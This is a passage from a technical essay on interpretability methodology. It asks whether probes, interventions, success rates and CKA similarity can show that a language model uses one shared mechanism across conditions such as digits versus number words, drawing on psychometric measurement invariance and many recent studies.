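Standardizing requires no labels in the new condition, but it assumes that both conditions contain the same mix of cases. If 90% of the word problems in the example required a carry, their overall average would be 3.3 instead of 2.5. Recentering on that average would move the threshold to 3.3, and the probe would miss about 34% of the carries. If possible, a researcher should balance the inputs or recenter on the midpoint between the two classes.

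Mishra and colleagues found a milder failure that probably involves both direction and offset. They rewrote 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. They then trained probes for correctness on the textbook style. In the other styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 across four models, so the probes mostly preserved the ranking of answers, although the best threshold changed. They chose the best layer separately for each style, which is more lenient than configural invariance, but a median of eight layers did about as well as the best one. Changing the source of the questions lowered AUROC more than changing their style did, by 0.12 on one other exam collection and by 0.21 on another.

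When the task changes more, the directions can have little in common. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct, and found little similarity between classifiers from different tasks. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares correctness directions from three tests, ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA, in five models. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. With the numbers from the example, a cosine of 0.17 would mean an error rate of about 37% even after recentering.

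Two directions with a small cosine can still be related. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and the cosine of two random directions in that many dimensions is typically around 0.016. The largest cosine in this model was 0.10, well above that, and noise in estimating the directions lowers the measured cosines. The ARC-Challenge direction also improved on the models' ordinary answers on TruthfulQA, by 12.9 percentage points for Gemma and 4.8 for Qwen.

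These failures may also be due more to the variable than to the models. Being right about cell biology and avoiding a popular misconception may be different properties, and if so, there is no reason to expect them to have the same direction. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found that directions were largely shared within a dataset but nearly orthogonal between datasets. It considers whether this is because the datasets contain different kinds of error or because their prompt templates and labeling conventions differ. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some directions apply to all kinds of truth, others to a few, and many to only one. This resembles partial invariance in psychometrics.

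### A causal level

A model could encode the carry identically in both formats but use it in only one. Psychometricians have no level of invariance for this, because they cannot directly change a person's ability. The proposal therefore needs an additional, causal level, at which changing z in the activations has the same effect on the output in every condition. Removing the carry from the activations for "47 + 38" should change the answer from 85 to 75, and removing it for "forty-seven plus thirty-eight" should change the answer from "eighty-five" to "seventy-five" just as reliably.

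An intervention may still affect the output differently in two formats when the directions and offsets are equal. For a small change in the activations, the effect on the output is that change multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, which depends on how later layers process the rest of the prompt. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits the effect of a direction into the three factors in its title. In experiments with 50 concepts and four models, capacity closely predicted how much an intervention changed the output probabilities. A researcher who found a weaker effect in one format could compare these factors between formats to find out why.

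Interchange interventions can test the causal level. The researcher can begin by swapping the carry between two problems written in digits, and separately between two written in words, using the direction she found for each format. If both swaps succeed, the model uses the carry in both formats.

Next, she can take the direction from digits and use it to swap the carry between two word problems. This tests whether the same direction is causally relevant in both formats. Mechanistic Validity describes a similar procedure for different tasks in *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap*, and treats a success rate above 0.8 as a sign of strong reuse. It warns that the overlap could still be a coincidence. The procedure can succeed when directions from one task are applied to the other but fail in reverse, for instance if one task uses a larger set of directions that includes the other's.

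The most demanding version transplants a carry from a digit problem into a word problem, and it can fail just because the offsets differ. In the example, a carry from a digit problem has a component of about 2. If the later layers are calibrated to the normal values for word problems, they will treat anything below 2.5 as no carry, and the transplant will succeed only about 16% of the time, even though both formats use the same direction in the same way. Adding 1.5 to the transplanted value would raise this to about 98%. So when a transplant between conditions fails, the researcher should correct for the offset and try again before concluding that there are two mechanisms. Feucht and colleagues also transplanted activations between conditions, from plain sums into questions about months, and often succeeded.

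*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows why the causal level needs its own test. The researchers gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms, in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They then ranked each model's attention heads in two ways. One ranking measured how much transplanting a head's activations into scrambled prompts raised the probability of the right answer. The other measured how well a head's output grouped prompts by relation, regardless of format. In each model, the top 20 heads in the two rankings had between zero and four heads in common.

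The researchers also summed the outputs of the top heads into one vector per relation and format, and used these vectors to steer Llama-3.1-70B. In one example, the model was about to translate "salty" into French, and the antonym vector was supposed to make it write "sweet". The vector from the causally important heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it came from English open-ended prompts, but mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket when it came from multiple-choice prompts. The vector from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from.

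A researcher who looked only for stable representations would have picked the format-independent heads and overestimated how stable the model's main mechanism is. The causally important heads' vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while vectors from the same format had an average cosine of 0.90. Format apparently accounts for most of each vector, which in the proposed model is a large difference in offset. This does not quite show that the heads also use different directions in different formats, and testing that would require subtracting each format's average first. Opiełka and colleagues also report that transplants between formats identified the same causally important heads, so the formats seem to share at least the site.

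### Where the analogy with psychometrics breaks down

Psychometricians infer a trait from how answers to different items vary together, whereas here the researcher chooses the variable z before looking at the activations, and the model may not represent it. For example, a model that adds two-digit numbers with rules of thumb may not represent a carry at all, but a probe could still predict the carry from the last digits. High decoding accuracy in every format would then be evidence only of a shared representation of digits. The labels must also mean the same thing in every condition, which is true for a carry but may not be for correctness. This assumption plays roughly the same role as the choice of anchor items in a test.

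Researchers can look for stable directions without choosing z. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) compare how activations change when a prompt is paraphrased with how they change when its meaning is altered. For each direction, they divide the variation due to changes in meaning by the variation due to paraphrase, and keep the directions with the highest ratios. Swapping components between paraphrases barely affected the output, while swapping them between prompts with different meanings affected it a lot. The method is useful for finding candidates, but a search for invariant directions will tend to find some, so researchers have to test them on kinds of paraphrase not used in the search.

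Inputs also differ from an exam's test takers, who come from a population that exists independently of the exam, because the researcher writes the addition problems herself. Her estimates of a and d are averages over those problems, so they could change if she used larger numbers. But she can give the model the same problem in both formats without worrying that it will remember it, then subtract one set of activations from the other. If only the offset differs between formats, the average difference will be the same for problems with and without a carry. If the average difference depends on the carry, the direction has changed.

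She can also generate as many problems as she likes, which makes significance tests a poor guide. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* counts a measure as invariant across prompt templates if a test for differences gives a p-value above 0.05. With enough prompts, almost any measure would fail this test, so an equivalence test would be better. In the example, a shift of 0.2 in the offset lowers the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the researcher could use 0.2 as her threshold. With thousands of inputs, she could easily check whether the shift is smaller than that.

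Finally, the coordinates of activations are partly arbitrary, unlike exam items, which are fixed questions with their own meaning. A shift in a single coordinate between formats is therefore much less informative than a shift in a single item.

### Ranking the evidence

For a claim that a model uses a shared mechanism, the tests can be ranked from weakest to strongest:

| Finding | What it supports | What may still be true |
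|---|---|---|
| Separate probes find z in every condition | The information is available in each | The encodings are unrelated, or the model uses none of them |
| One probe works in every condition | The direction is shared, and the offset too if one threshold works | The model does not use what the probe measures |
| Moving activations along the shared direction changes the output in every condition | The direction can affect the output | The change disrupts the model or activates a dormant pathway |
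| Swaps between conditions give the predicted answers on new inputs, and controls fail | The variable has the same causal role | Other mechanisms contribute as well |

The order follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals, as used in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Evidence for one type of claim is not enough for the next. A probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request supports only the claim that refusal is decodable. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a causal claim, but only for the prompts and changes tested. Neither result is enough to answer the counterfactual question of what would have happened on a particular prompt under a change that nobody made.

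In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models the answers of 272 students to one psychological questionnaire and had the models predict the same students' answers to six others. Probes on the activations of nine models predicted answers that correlated with one another in a pattern similar to the students' own, but more strongly. A test with synthetic data showed that the probing method itself accounted for part of this added strength. Attempts to steer the models gave mixed results. The match with the human pattern was significant in one run on Llama 8B (r = 0.28) but not in another (r = 0.14). Hsu and colleagues conclude that the information can be decoded and is arranged in a humanlike way, but they do not claim that the models use the probed directions to produce their answers.

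A score means little without controls, even at the top of the ranking. Mechanistic Validity illustrates this with invented numbers. If swaps succeed 48% of the time, but swaps along random directions succeed 38% of the time and the same procedure on an untrained network reaches 33%, the finding is a gain of 10 percentage points over random directions or 15 over the untrained network. These controls help catch the false matches that Lin and Liu and others warn about. A comparison of conditions also needs a control variable, which the swap should leave unchanged. For example, swapping the carry should not change whether the model treats the first number as even.

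Researchers can also safeguard the test by writing down their predictions before running it. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and check it on models they have not examined. They would then intervene at several strengths to see whether the effect grows as expected. To apply the same approach to conditions within one model, researchers could fit the directions on digits and number words, then predict the results of swaps in a third format, such as Roman numerals.

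### Checking the tests on known cases

Before trusting an invariance test on a language model, one should know how often it gives the right verdict when the answer is known. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, provide the most thorough check of a method that fits the proposed model. They study words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk", and split a word's average activation in each use into four parts:

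average + word effect + class effect + interaction.

The class effect is the difference between nouns and verbs that all words share, and the interaction is what is specific to one word in one class. If we treat the words as values of z and the two classes as conditions, a class effect is a difference in offset, and an interaction means that the differences between words depend on the class. Metric invariance therefore requires the interaction to be zero, and full scalar invariance requires the class effect to be zero as well.

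Noise makes an interaction hard to measure because the squared length of the estimate includes the squared length of its sampling error, so it would be positive even if there were no interaction. Houghton and colleagues avoid this by dividing the occurrences of each word into two halves, estimating the interaction in each, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Suppose the true squared length is 1 and the errors add 3 in each half. The squared length of either estimate then averages 4, but the dot product averages 1 because the errors in the two halves are independent and cancel out on average.

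The method was tested on artificial activations with components of known size, generated without training any model, in 252,000 runs with different settings. With 24 occurrences per word and class and at least 768 coordinates, the median estimate was 10.1% when the interaction made up 10% of the structure, and the method detected the interaction every time. When there was no interaction, the median estimate was zero and the method reported an interaction in 5% of runs, as intended. Increasing the noise to 50 times the variation between words and classes hardly changed the estimates. Small samples were less reliable, and with ten occurrences and no interaction, one run in twenty gave an estimate above 6.4%.

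These simulations show that the method measures activations correctly, but not what a trained network's activations will look like. To find out, Houghton and colleagues trained 37,800 small networks on artificial languages. Some of the languages had no interaction, so a network could have learned them with perfectly parallel representations. Networks with ReLU units often developed a small interaction anyway. Its median size was only 0.6% in the widest networks, but the method detected an interaction in 45% of runs across all widths. Exact metric invariance is therefore too strict a standard for networks like these, and a researcher has to consider how large a violation is.

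In six pretrained language models, the interaction between words and the noun–verb distinction was much larger, accounting for 10% to 24% of the structure, while the effect of the word itself accounted for 66% to 85%. So most of what distinguishes words is common to their noun and verb uses, but a substantial part is not. That may be appropriate, since "walk" does not mean quite the same thing as a noun and as a verb.

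This calibration concerns representations, but a test for shared mechanisms also needs models whose mechanisms are known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to create them. Its task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and built each one into a transformer. They then made 100 variants of each transformer, with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so it was impossible to tell from their accuracy which algorithm they used.

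The researchers then compared the models' activations and counted two models as similar if a linear map could turn one's activations into the other's. They scored pairs of algorithms from 0 to 1, with a high score if models using different algorithms were as similar to each other as models using the same one. Variants of a single algorithm scored high. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but was 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method thus distinguished the algorithms and reflected how closely related they were.

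All of these comparisons are between models. To calibrate a test that compares conditions within one model, researchers could build some models that sort the list whether it is in digits or in words, and others that sort when it is in digits but count when it is in words. Both kinds would answer correctly in both formats. A good test should find a shared mechanism only in the models that always sort, and should still find it if researchers add a constant shift to those models' activations for words.

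## Whether success rates can distinguish one mechanism from many

Arithmetic modulo 5 uses the numbers 0 to 4 and wraps around, so 3 + 4 = 2, and there are only 25 possible sums. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that answer all 25 correctly and with the same confidence, for example 83% for the right answer and about 4% for each wrong one. One system looks up each sum in a table and the other applies a single rule. No success rate or other score based on their answers can distinguish them, but they respond differently when someone changes their internal numbers.

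### Counting the ways to change a table and a rule

Both systems score each of the five possible answers and convert the scores into probabilities. The table stores a separate set of scores for each sum. Adding the same amount to all five scores in a set leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities for each sum can vary in only four independent ways. With 25 sums, the table allows 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes.

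The rule uses the same five scores for every sum. Each score is for a distance, meaning how far a candidate answer lies above the correct one, counting around the circle. For 3 + 4, the answer 2 is at distance 0 and 3 is at distance 1. Raising the score for distance 1 makes 3 a more likely answer to 3 + 4 and 1 a more likely answer to 0 + 0, and it has the same effect on the other 23 sums. The five scores allow only 5 − 1 = 4 independent changes.

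For arithmetic modulo p, the table allows p²(p − 1) changes and the rule allows p − 1. When p is 11, that is 1,210 and 10. Unused or duplicated parameters do not affect these counts, because they create no new ways to change the predictions. Lžičař also proves a general formula for rules that treat some cases alike. The count is the number of groups of input–answer combinations whose scores must change together, minus the number of groups of inputs that the rule treats alike. When p is 5, this gives 125 − 25 = 100 for the table and 5 − 1 = 4 for the rule.

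The difference between the table and the rule matters when retraining them. Correcting one entry in the table leaves the other 24 sums unchanged, while any change to the rule's list affects all 25.

Researchers cannot tell from the count which kind of system a trained network is, because they have to specify in advance which changes to allow. Lžičař trained ordinary networks on all 25 sums. The networks reached 100% accuracy and allowed 100 independent changes, but only 4 when Lžičař kept just the part of each change that a shared rule would permit. Untrained networks with random weights gave the same two counts, so the counts reflect the architecture and the researcher's choice rather than anything the networks learned.

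Lžičař also tested transformers whose weights were compiled from written programs, so their mechanisms were known. At four intermediate steps, the two directions that the program used predicted almost perfectly what disabling that step would do. Other named pairs of directions left a relative error of at least 0.67. But disabling the step meant removing those same two directions, so accurate predictions were nearly guaranteed. At the programs' final step, 500 random pairs did equally well. The method can only check a hypothesis about a mechanism that someone has already supplied.

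### Why a finite test leaves the rule open

Most generalization claims cover far more inputs than anyone can test. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke to such claims. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Her answers so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Those answers do not determine whether 68 + 57 should be 125 or 5.

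An evaluator can include 68 + 57 in the test, but a similar rule with a higher threshold will fit the longer test. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of unfamiliar inputs does not establish that a model has learned the rule. This is correct, but the same limit applies to interventions, so it gives no reason to prefer evidence about mechanisms. Either kind of evidence supports a claim about new inputs only if we assume that some rules are more plausible than others.

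### Averages, familiar items and perfect scores

On real benchmarks, an average score can hide a type of problem that a model always gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sorts algebra problems along nine dimensions of difficulty. Accuracy was close to 100% for nearly every kind of operator. On multiplication, frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight-digit numbers, smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four digits, and every model failed at 15. If a test had 950 items that a model always solves and 50 fifteen-digit multiplications that it never solves, the model would score 95%.

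Reporting each condition separately helps, but the labels may not identify the cause of a failure. For example, accuracy collapsed on expressions longer than 201 tokens, but *Beyond Accuracy* attributes this to their deep nesting and long chains of steps rather than to length itself. An ability profile has the same limitation because it can separate only the demands that someone has rated.

Test items may also be too similar to the training data. Barman and colleagues report that models solved almost all sums with numbers no longer than those in their training data, but failed abruptly on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but did not eliminate the abrupt failure. A test that went only slightly beyond the training data could have missed it.

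Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule would get worse gradually. But earlier studies they cite found that success on longer numbers also depends strongly on how a network represents positions. A network might have learned to carry and still fail because it cannot line up digits in positions it never saw during training.

Perfect scores also provide little information about mechanism. A model that solves all 250 items on a test could still fail up to about 1.2% of items of the same kind, by the usual 95% bound, and the score is even weaker evidence about other kinds. Classifiers with equal test accuracy can classify new inputs differently. A perfect score also leaves no errors to study, and errors are often the best evidence of a mechanism available from outputs.

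### Several mechanisms behind one accuracy

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer on a task where it was possible to measure how much shortcuts could solve. Each sequence lists facts such as "ab = c", and the model has to complete the last one. The letters stand for elements of a group, which is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules, like addition on a clock face. The letters' meanings change from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot memorize them.

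With 200 facts in a sequence, the model could answer about 90% of questions by copying, compared with 45% when there were 50 facts. High accuracy on long sequences was therefore weak evidence of algebra. Todd and colleagues then wrote five sets of questions, each designed so that a particular method would give the answer:

| Method | What the earlier facts provide | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
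|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same fact | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reversed copying | "ba = c" when the question is "ab =" | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Identity | Evidence that one letter acts like zero in addition | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Cancellation | Facts that rule out the wrong answers | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Associativity | Facts that give the answer when chained together | 60.2% | 56.5% |

The model's accuracy, averaged over sequences of different lengths, was 92.4%. Todd and colleagues applied the methods to ordinary sequences one at a time and counted for each only the questions that earlier methods had not solved. Copying could solve 67.9% of the questions and reversed copying another 12.1%. Associativity, applied last, added only 3.6%, so a model that failed all of those questions would have lost less than four points overall.

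Even the 60% success rate on associativity is hard to interpret. Todd and colleagues suggest that the model partially learned the property. But if the model used cancellation to narrow the choice to two letters and then guessed, it would be right half the time without using associativity.

These percentages show which methods could solve a question, not which one the model used. To find out, Todd and colleagues moved the output of one attention head from a sequence where copying works into one where it does not. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. When they inserted a false duplicate of the fact in question, the head also promoted the wrong answer from that duplicate.

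The same head also handles reversed copying. On identity questions, it lowers the score of the letter that acts like zero, while another head raises the scores of both letters in the question. The model thus has several mechanisms that share a head, which its success rates could not have shown, although they did suggest where to look.

### The bag of heuristics and what followed

The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 also combines several mechanisms. It was the main source of correct answers in all four models they studied, including one with 70 billion parameters. To check that the heuristics mattered, they disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. Since several heuristics contribute to every answer, the others could often make up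 for the missing one.

They also looked for the cause of wrong answers. Slightly more rules applied to the problems a model got wrong than to those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer somewhat less support. The rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier, different mechanism.

Later studies found more organization. Feucht and colleagues set the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, and accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they disabled all the other neurons in the same layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. These neurons work more like one adder with several parts than a loose collection of rules.

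A model can also have different success rates in conditions where it uses some of the same components. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. Its accuracy on multiplication was 75% for equations, 97% for code and 65% for word problems, but a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When the model solved a problem in code or words but failed it as an equation, Naganna and colleagues copied those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions and 80–85% of multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

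They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than separate circuits. This may be too strong, because many of the shared addition neurons respond to properties of the result, so the transplant may have supplied the answer. The original failure could have happened earlier, for instance when the model read the numbers, and the experiment did not test the earlier layers. The neurons also matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats only 31% of the time, although the types overlapped considerably.

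Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied a newer model, Gemma4-12B-it, on sums and differences presented as text or as images. They used only problems it solved in both forms, so its success rate was 100% in each. They then found directions in its activations that let them swap one answer for another. When they reused the directions from one form in the other, the swaps kept 53% of their effect. When they rotated and rescaled the changes to fit the other form, the swaps kept 91%. So the model arranges numbers in closely related ways for text and images, but along partly different directions, which the equal success rates could not have shown.

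Results from Llama may not hold for newer models. Juan and colleagues found that repeating patterns like those in Llama's adder account for 84% of the effect of such swaps in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma 4.

### Correlated scores without a common ability

People often infer a common ability from correlations between scores on different tasks. If models that are good at arithmetic also tend to be good at translation and programming, a general capability seems to explain why. Psychologists have made the same inference about people for over a century. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a single general factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence test scores, and most researchers interpret it as a cause of people's performance.

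Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation for why tests correlate in 1916. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes it, each test draws on some of a large number of small elements, which Thomson called bonds, and every bond is equally likely to be involved. Tests correlate because they share bonds, even if no single ability is involved in all of them.

Suppose that there are six independent processes and four tests:

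| Test | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| Sums | 1, 2, 3 |
| Word problems | 1, 4, 5 |
| Programming | 2, 4, 6 |
| Logic puzzles | 3, 5, 6 |

A model's score on each test is the total strength of the three processes that the test uses. If each process has a variance of 1 across models, each score has a variance of 3. Any two tests share exactly one process, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/3. A single general factor with a loading of 0.58 on every test would fit these correlations perfectly, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about 1/3, even though no process contributes to more than two tests.

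The same thing happens with thousands of processes. If each test uses a random half of them, any two tests will have about half of their processes in common. Their correlation will be about 0.5, and a general factor will account for about half of the variance, which is within the usual range for human intelligence tests.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that intelligence researchers have largely ignored Thomson's theory but cannot easily dismiss it, because nobody seems able to design a test that measures only one thing. More recent versions of the theory include some general processes alongside specialized ones. Thomson's model shows that correlations cannot establish a common ability, but it does not prove that one is absent.

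An intervention would distinguish the two explanations. Strengthening process 1 in the example would help with sums and word problems but not with programming or logic puzzles, whereas strengthening a common ability would help with all four. The explanations also make different predictions about a fifth test, because it might use none of the six processes.

### Differences between models and processes within one

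Correlations across models also describe how models differ from one another, not what happens inside any one of them. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* explains that psychologists derive *g* from differences between people, whereas proponents of the theory of general intelligence interpret it as something at work within each person. Someone who infers a shared mechanism from a leaderboard likewise uses differences between models to draw a conclusion about what happens within each one.

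A correlation between success rates on two tasks does not show that one mechanism handles both. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 50%, 70% and 90% on translation and 40%, 60% and 80% on arithmetic. The scores correlate perfectly, but each model could have separate mechanisms for the two tasks that both improve with size. Success rates can also fail to correlate when the tasks share a mechanism. Suppose three models use the same flawless adder for plain sums and for questions about months, and differ only in how well they convert a sum into a month. All three score 100% on sums, so their scores on sums cannot correlate with their scores on the month questions.

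Researchers have to look inside a model to learn what its tasks share, for example by finding which components each task needs. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B were important for that operation alone. That partial overlap looks somewhat like Thomson's model. By contrast, Feucht and colleagues found an adder that handles months, weekdays and hours as well as plain numbers. A model's "arithmetic ability" may therefore include one mechanism that several tasks share almost completely and others that overlap only in part.

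### What well-chosen tests can rule out

Supporters of the performance standard can accept all of this and reply that it only counts against badly chosen tests. A single average may reveal little about mechanisms, but a test on which two mechanisms would produce different answers can rule one of them out, as Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans did.

A model that reliably adds randomly chosen pairs of numbers with up to 15 digits cannot be using a complete lookup table, because there are about 10³⁰ such pairs, far more than any network could store. It could still be using a collection of partial rules, so evaluators need items on which such rules would disagree.

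*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) assembled 1,000 problems for a similar purpose, each chosen to favor one of three methods. For example, 49 × 51 suits rounding and adjusting, because it is one less than 50 × 50, while 47 × 60 suits splitting the numbers by place value. The study notes that accuracy alone shows when models fail but not which procedure they tend to follow.

Errors can be informative too. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the last digits wrong, it usually still had the right parity, so an even digit became another even digit. Wrong leading digits were more often off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. Bolton and colleagues infer that the models keep track of parity more reliably than of exact digits.

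Interventions on Llama provide similar evidence. When Feucht and colleagues disabled two neurons that respond to whether a sum is odd or even, neighboring answers with the wrong parity became more likely. The models and the operation differed between the studies, so the agreement is only suggestive, but it shows how errors can lead to a hypothesis that researchers can then test inside the model. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) combines the two approaches by checking how well each candidate explanation predicts both a model's answers and the effects of interventions.

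The explanation that best predicts behavior can be wrong. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 image-recognition networks. They used one network to simulate people's judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out, then fitted all 20 networks to the simulated judgments. Even with millions of judgments, the network that had produced them was the best predictor less than 80% of the time.

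That is much better than the 5% expected from guessing, even though the conditions were unfavorable to the method. The pictures were random rather than chosen to separate the networks, the simulated judgments were as noisy as human ones, and each network could adjust its representation to fit the data. The result is a good reason to choose items that separate the candidates and to limit how much each candidate can adapt, but it does not show that behavioral tests must fail.

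Llama often adds correctly but then gives the wrong month, so a wrong answer rules out a shared adder only if the rest of the process works. Correct answers are also compatible with a mixture of mechanisms, such as a general rule and memorized answers for common cases.

Success rates cannot distinguish one mechanism from many on a closed set of inputs like the 25 sums, because a table and a rule can give the same answer to every one. For larger ranges, it depends on how well evaluators can choose tests, which researchers could measure directly. They could build models with known mechanisms and equal benchmark scores, as they would to calibrate an invariance test, and include some models that mix mechanisms. Two teams would then try to identify each model's mechanism without being told how it worked. The first could ask any questions but would see only the models' answers, while the second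 could also intervene on activations. If the first team identified the mechanisms about as often as the second, well-chosen tests would be enough for models of this kind. If it did worse, the types of model it misjudged would show where evaluators need internal evidence.

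## Whether similar representations are interchangeable

Activations are interchangeable only if the model can use those from one condition in place of those from the other. A similarity score does not test this, but researchers who want internal evidence often begin with one because comparing activations takes much less work than intervening on them. If a model's activations for a set of math problems are similar in English and German, for example, researchers may conclude that the model uses the same mechanism in both languages.

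### What CKA measures and ignores

The usual score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). A researcher runs matching inputs, such as translated sentences, in two conditions. She puts the activations into two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and subtracts each column's average. Then

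CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to compute the same number. For each condition, take the dot product of every pair of rows, which measures how alike the model represents those two inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting sets of dot products. It equals 1 if the inputs have the same arrangement in both conditions.

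Subtracting the averages removes any constant shift between the conditions. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either set of activations also leaves the CKA score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because separately trained networks use different coordinates. They did not want CKA to ignore every invertible linear map, because they proved that a score that does so cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs.

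Within one model, however, an invariance test needs to detect shifts and rotations, which CKA ignores. If the activations for number words were a shifted and rotated copy of those for digits, CKA would be 1, even though a probe trained on one format could fail completely on the other. Linear CKA is equivalent to Tucker's congruence coefficient, which psychometricians use to compare factors, but a high CKA between two conditions doesn't establish metric or scalar invariance.

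CKA also gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the first is 3 for problems with large numbers and −3 for problems with small ones, in both formats. When a problem is written in digits, the second coordinate is 1 if it requires a carry and −1 if it does not. When a problem is written in words, the second coordinate is 1 if the first number is even and −1 if it is odd. If all combinations are equally common, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. But the layer does not represent the carry at all for problems written in words, so the carry cannot be swapped between formats.

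The score can also be low when a swap would work. Suppose both formats encode size and carry, with values of ±3 for size and ±1 for carry in digits, but ±1 for size and ±3 for carry in words. CKA is then 18/82, or 0.22, although rescaling the two coordinates turns one format into the other exactly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that pairs of networks computing the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

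Something like the first case happens in language models. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words such as "bank" in two contexts, one about money and one about a river. In three models with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters, the word's two representations were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more alike again in the late ones. Yet the models' next-word predictions differed most in those late layers. When Scott and colleagues moved late activations from one context into the other, the predictions changed accordingly. This shows that a small remaining difference can determine the output, but not how common this is, because they had selected sentence pairs with clearly different predictions. They measured cosine similarity, which shares CKA's weakness in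 detecting small differences.

### Swaps between separately trained models

High similarity is still a useful clue, and the best evidence comes from models that shared no training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had each learned a single language. CKA between the last layers of two models averaged 0.78 when each sentence was paired with its translation, and 0.17 when it was paired with a sentence that was not its translation.

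They then fitted one rotation per layer to map one model's activations as closely as possible onto the other's. The nearest activation in the other language belonged to the right translation 0.2% of the time before the rotation and 88.7% of the time after it. CKA was 0.713 in both cases because rotation doesn't affect it.

Zhou and colleagues next tested whether another model could use the English model's rotated activations. They took the English model's activations for a country in a prompt about its capital, rotated them, and inserted them into the other model's prompt about a different country. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. Swaps within a single model raised it in 76–98% of cases, random activations in about half, and unrotated English activations in less than half. The measure counts any rise in probability,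 however small, so the models may often have kept their original answer, although Zhou and colleagues describe the swaps as flipping the prediction.

A more flexible linear map produced a higher CKA (0.762) than the rotation, but it found the right translation less often (81.4% of the time) and did worse in the swaps. Choosing between the two maps by CKA would therefore have led to the worse one.

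Zhou and colleagues tested swaps in one direction only, from English into five other languages. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are functionally similar only if a good map exists in each direction. If one representation contained everything the other has and more, swaps would work one way but not the other. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that judging a one-way swap only by its output can make representations seem similar when they are not.

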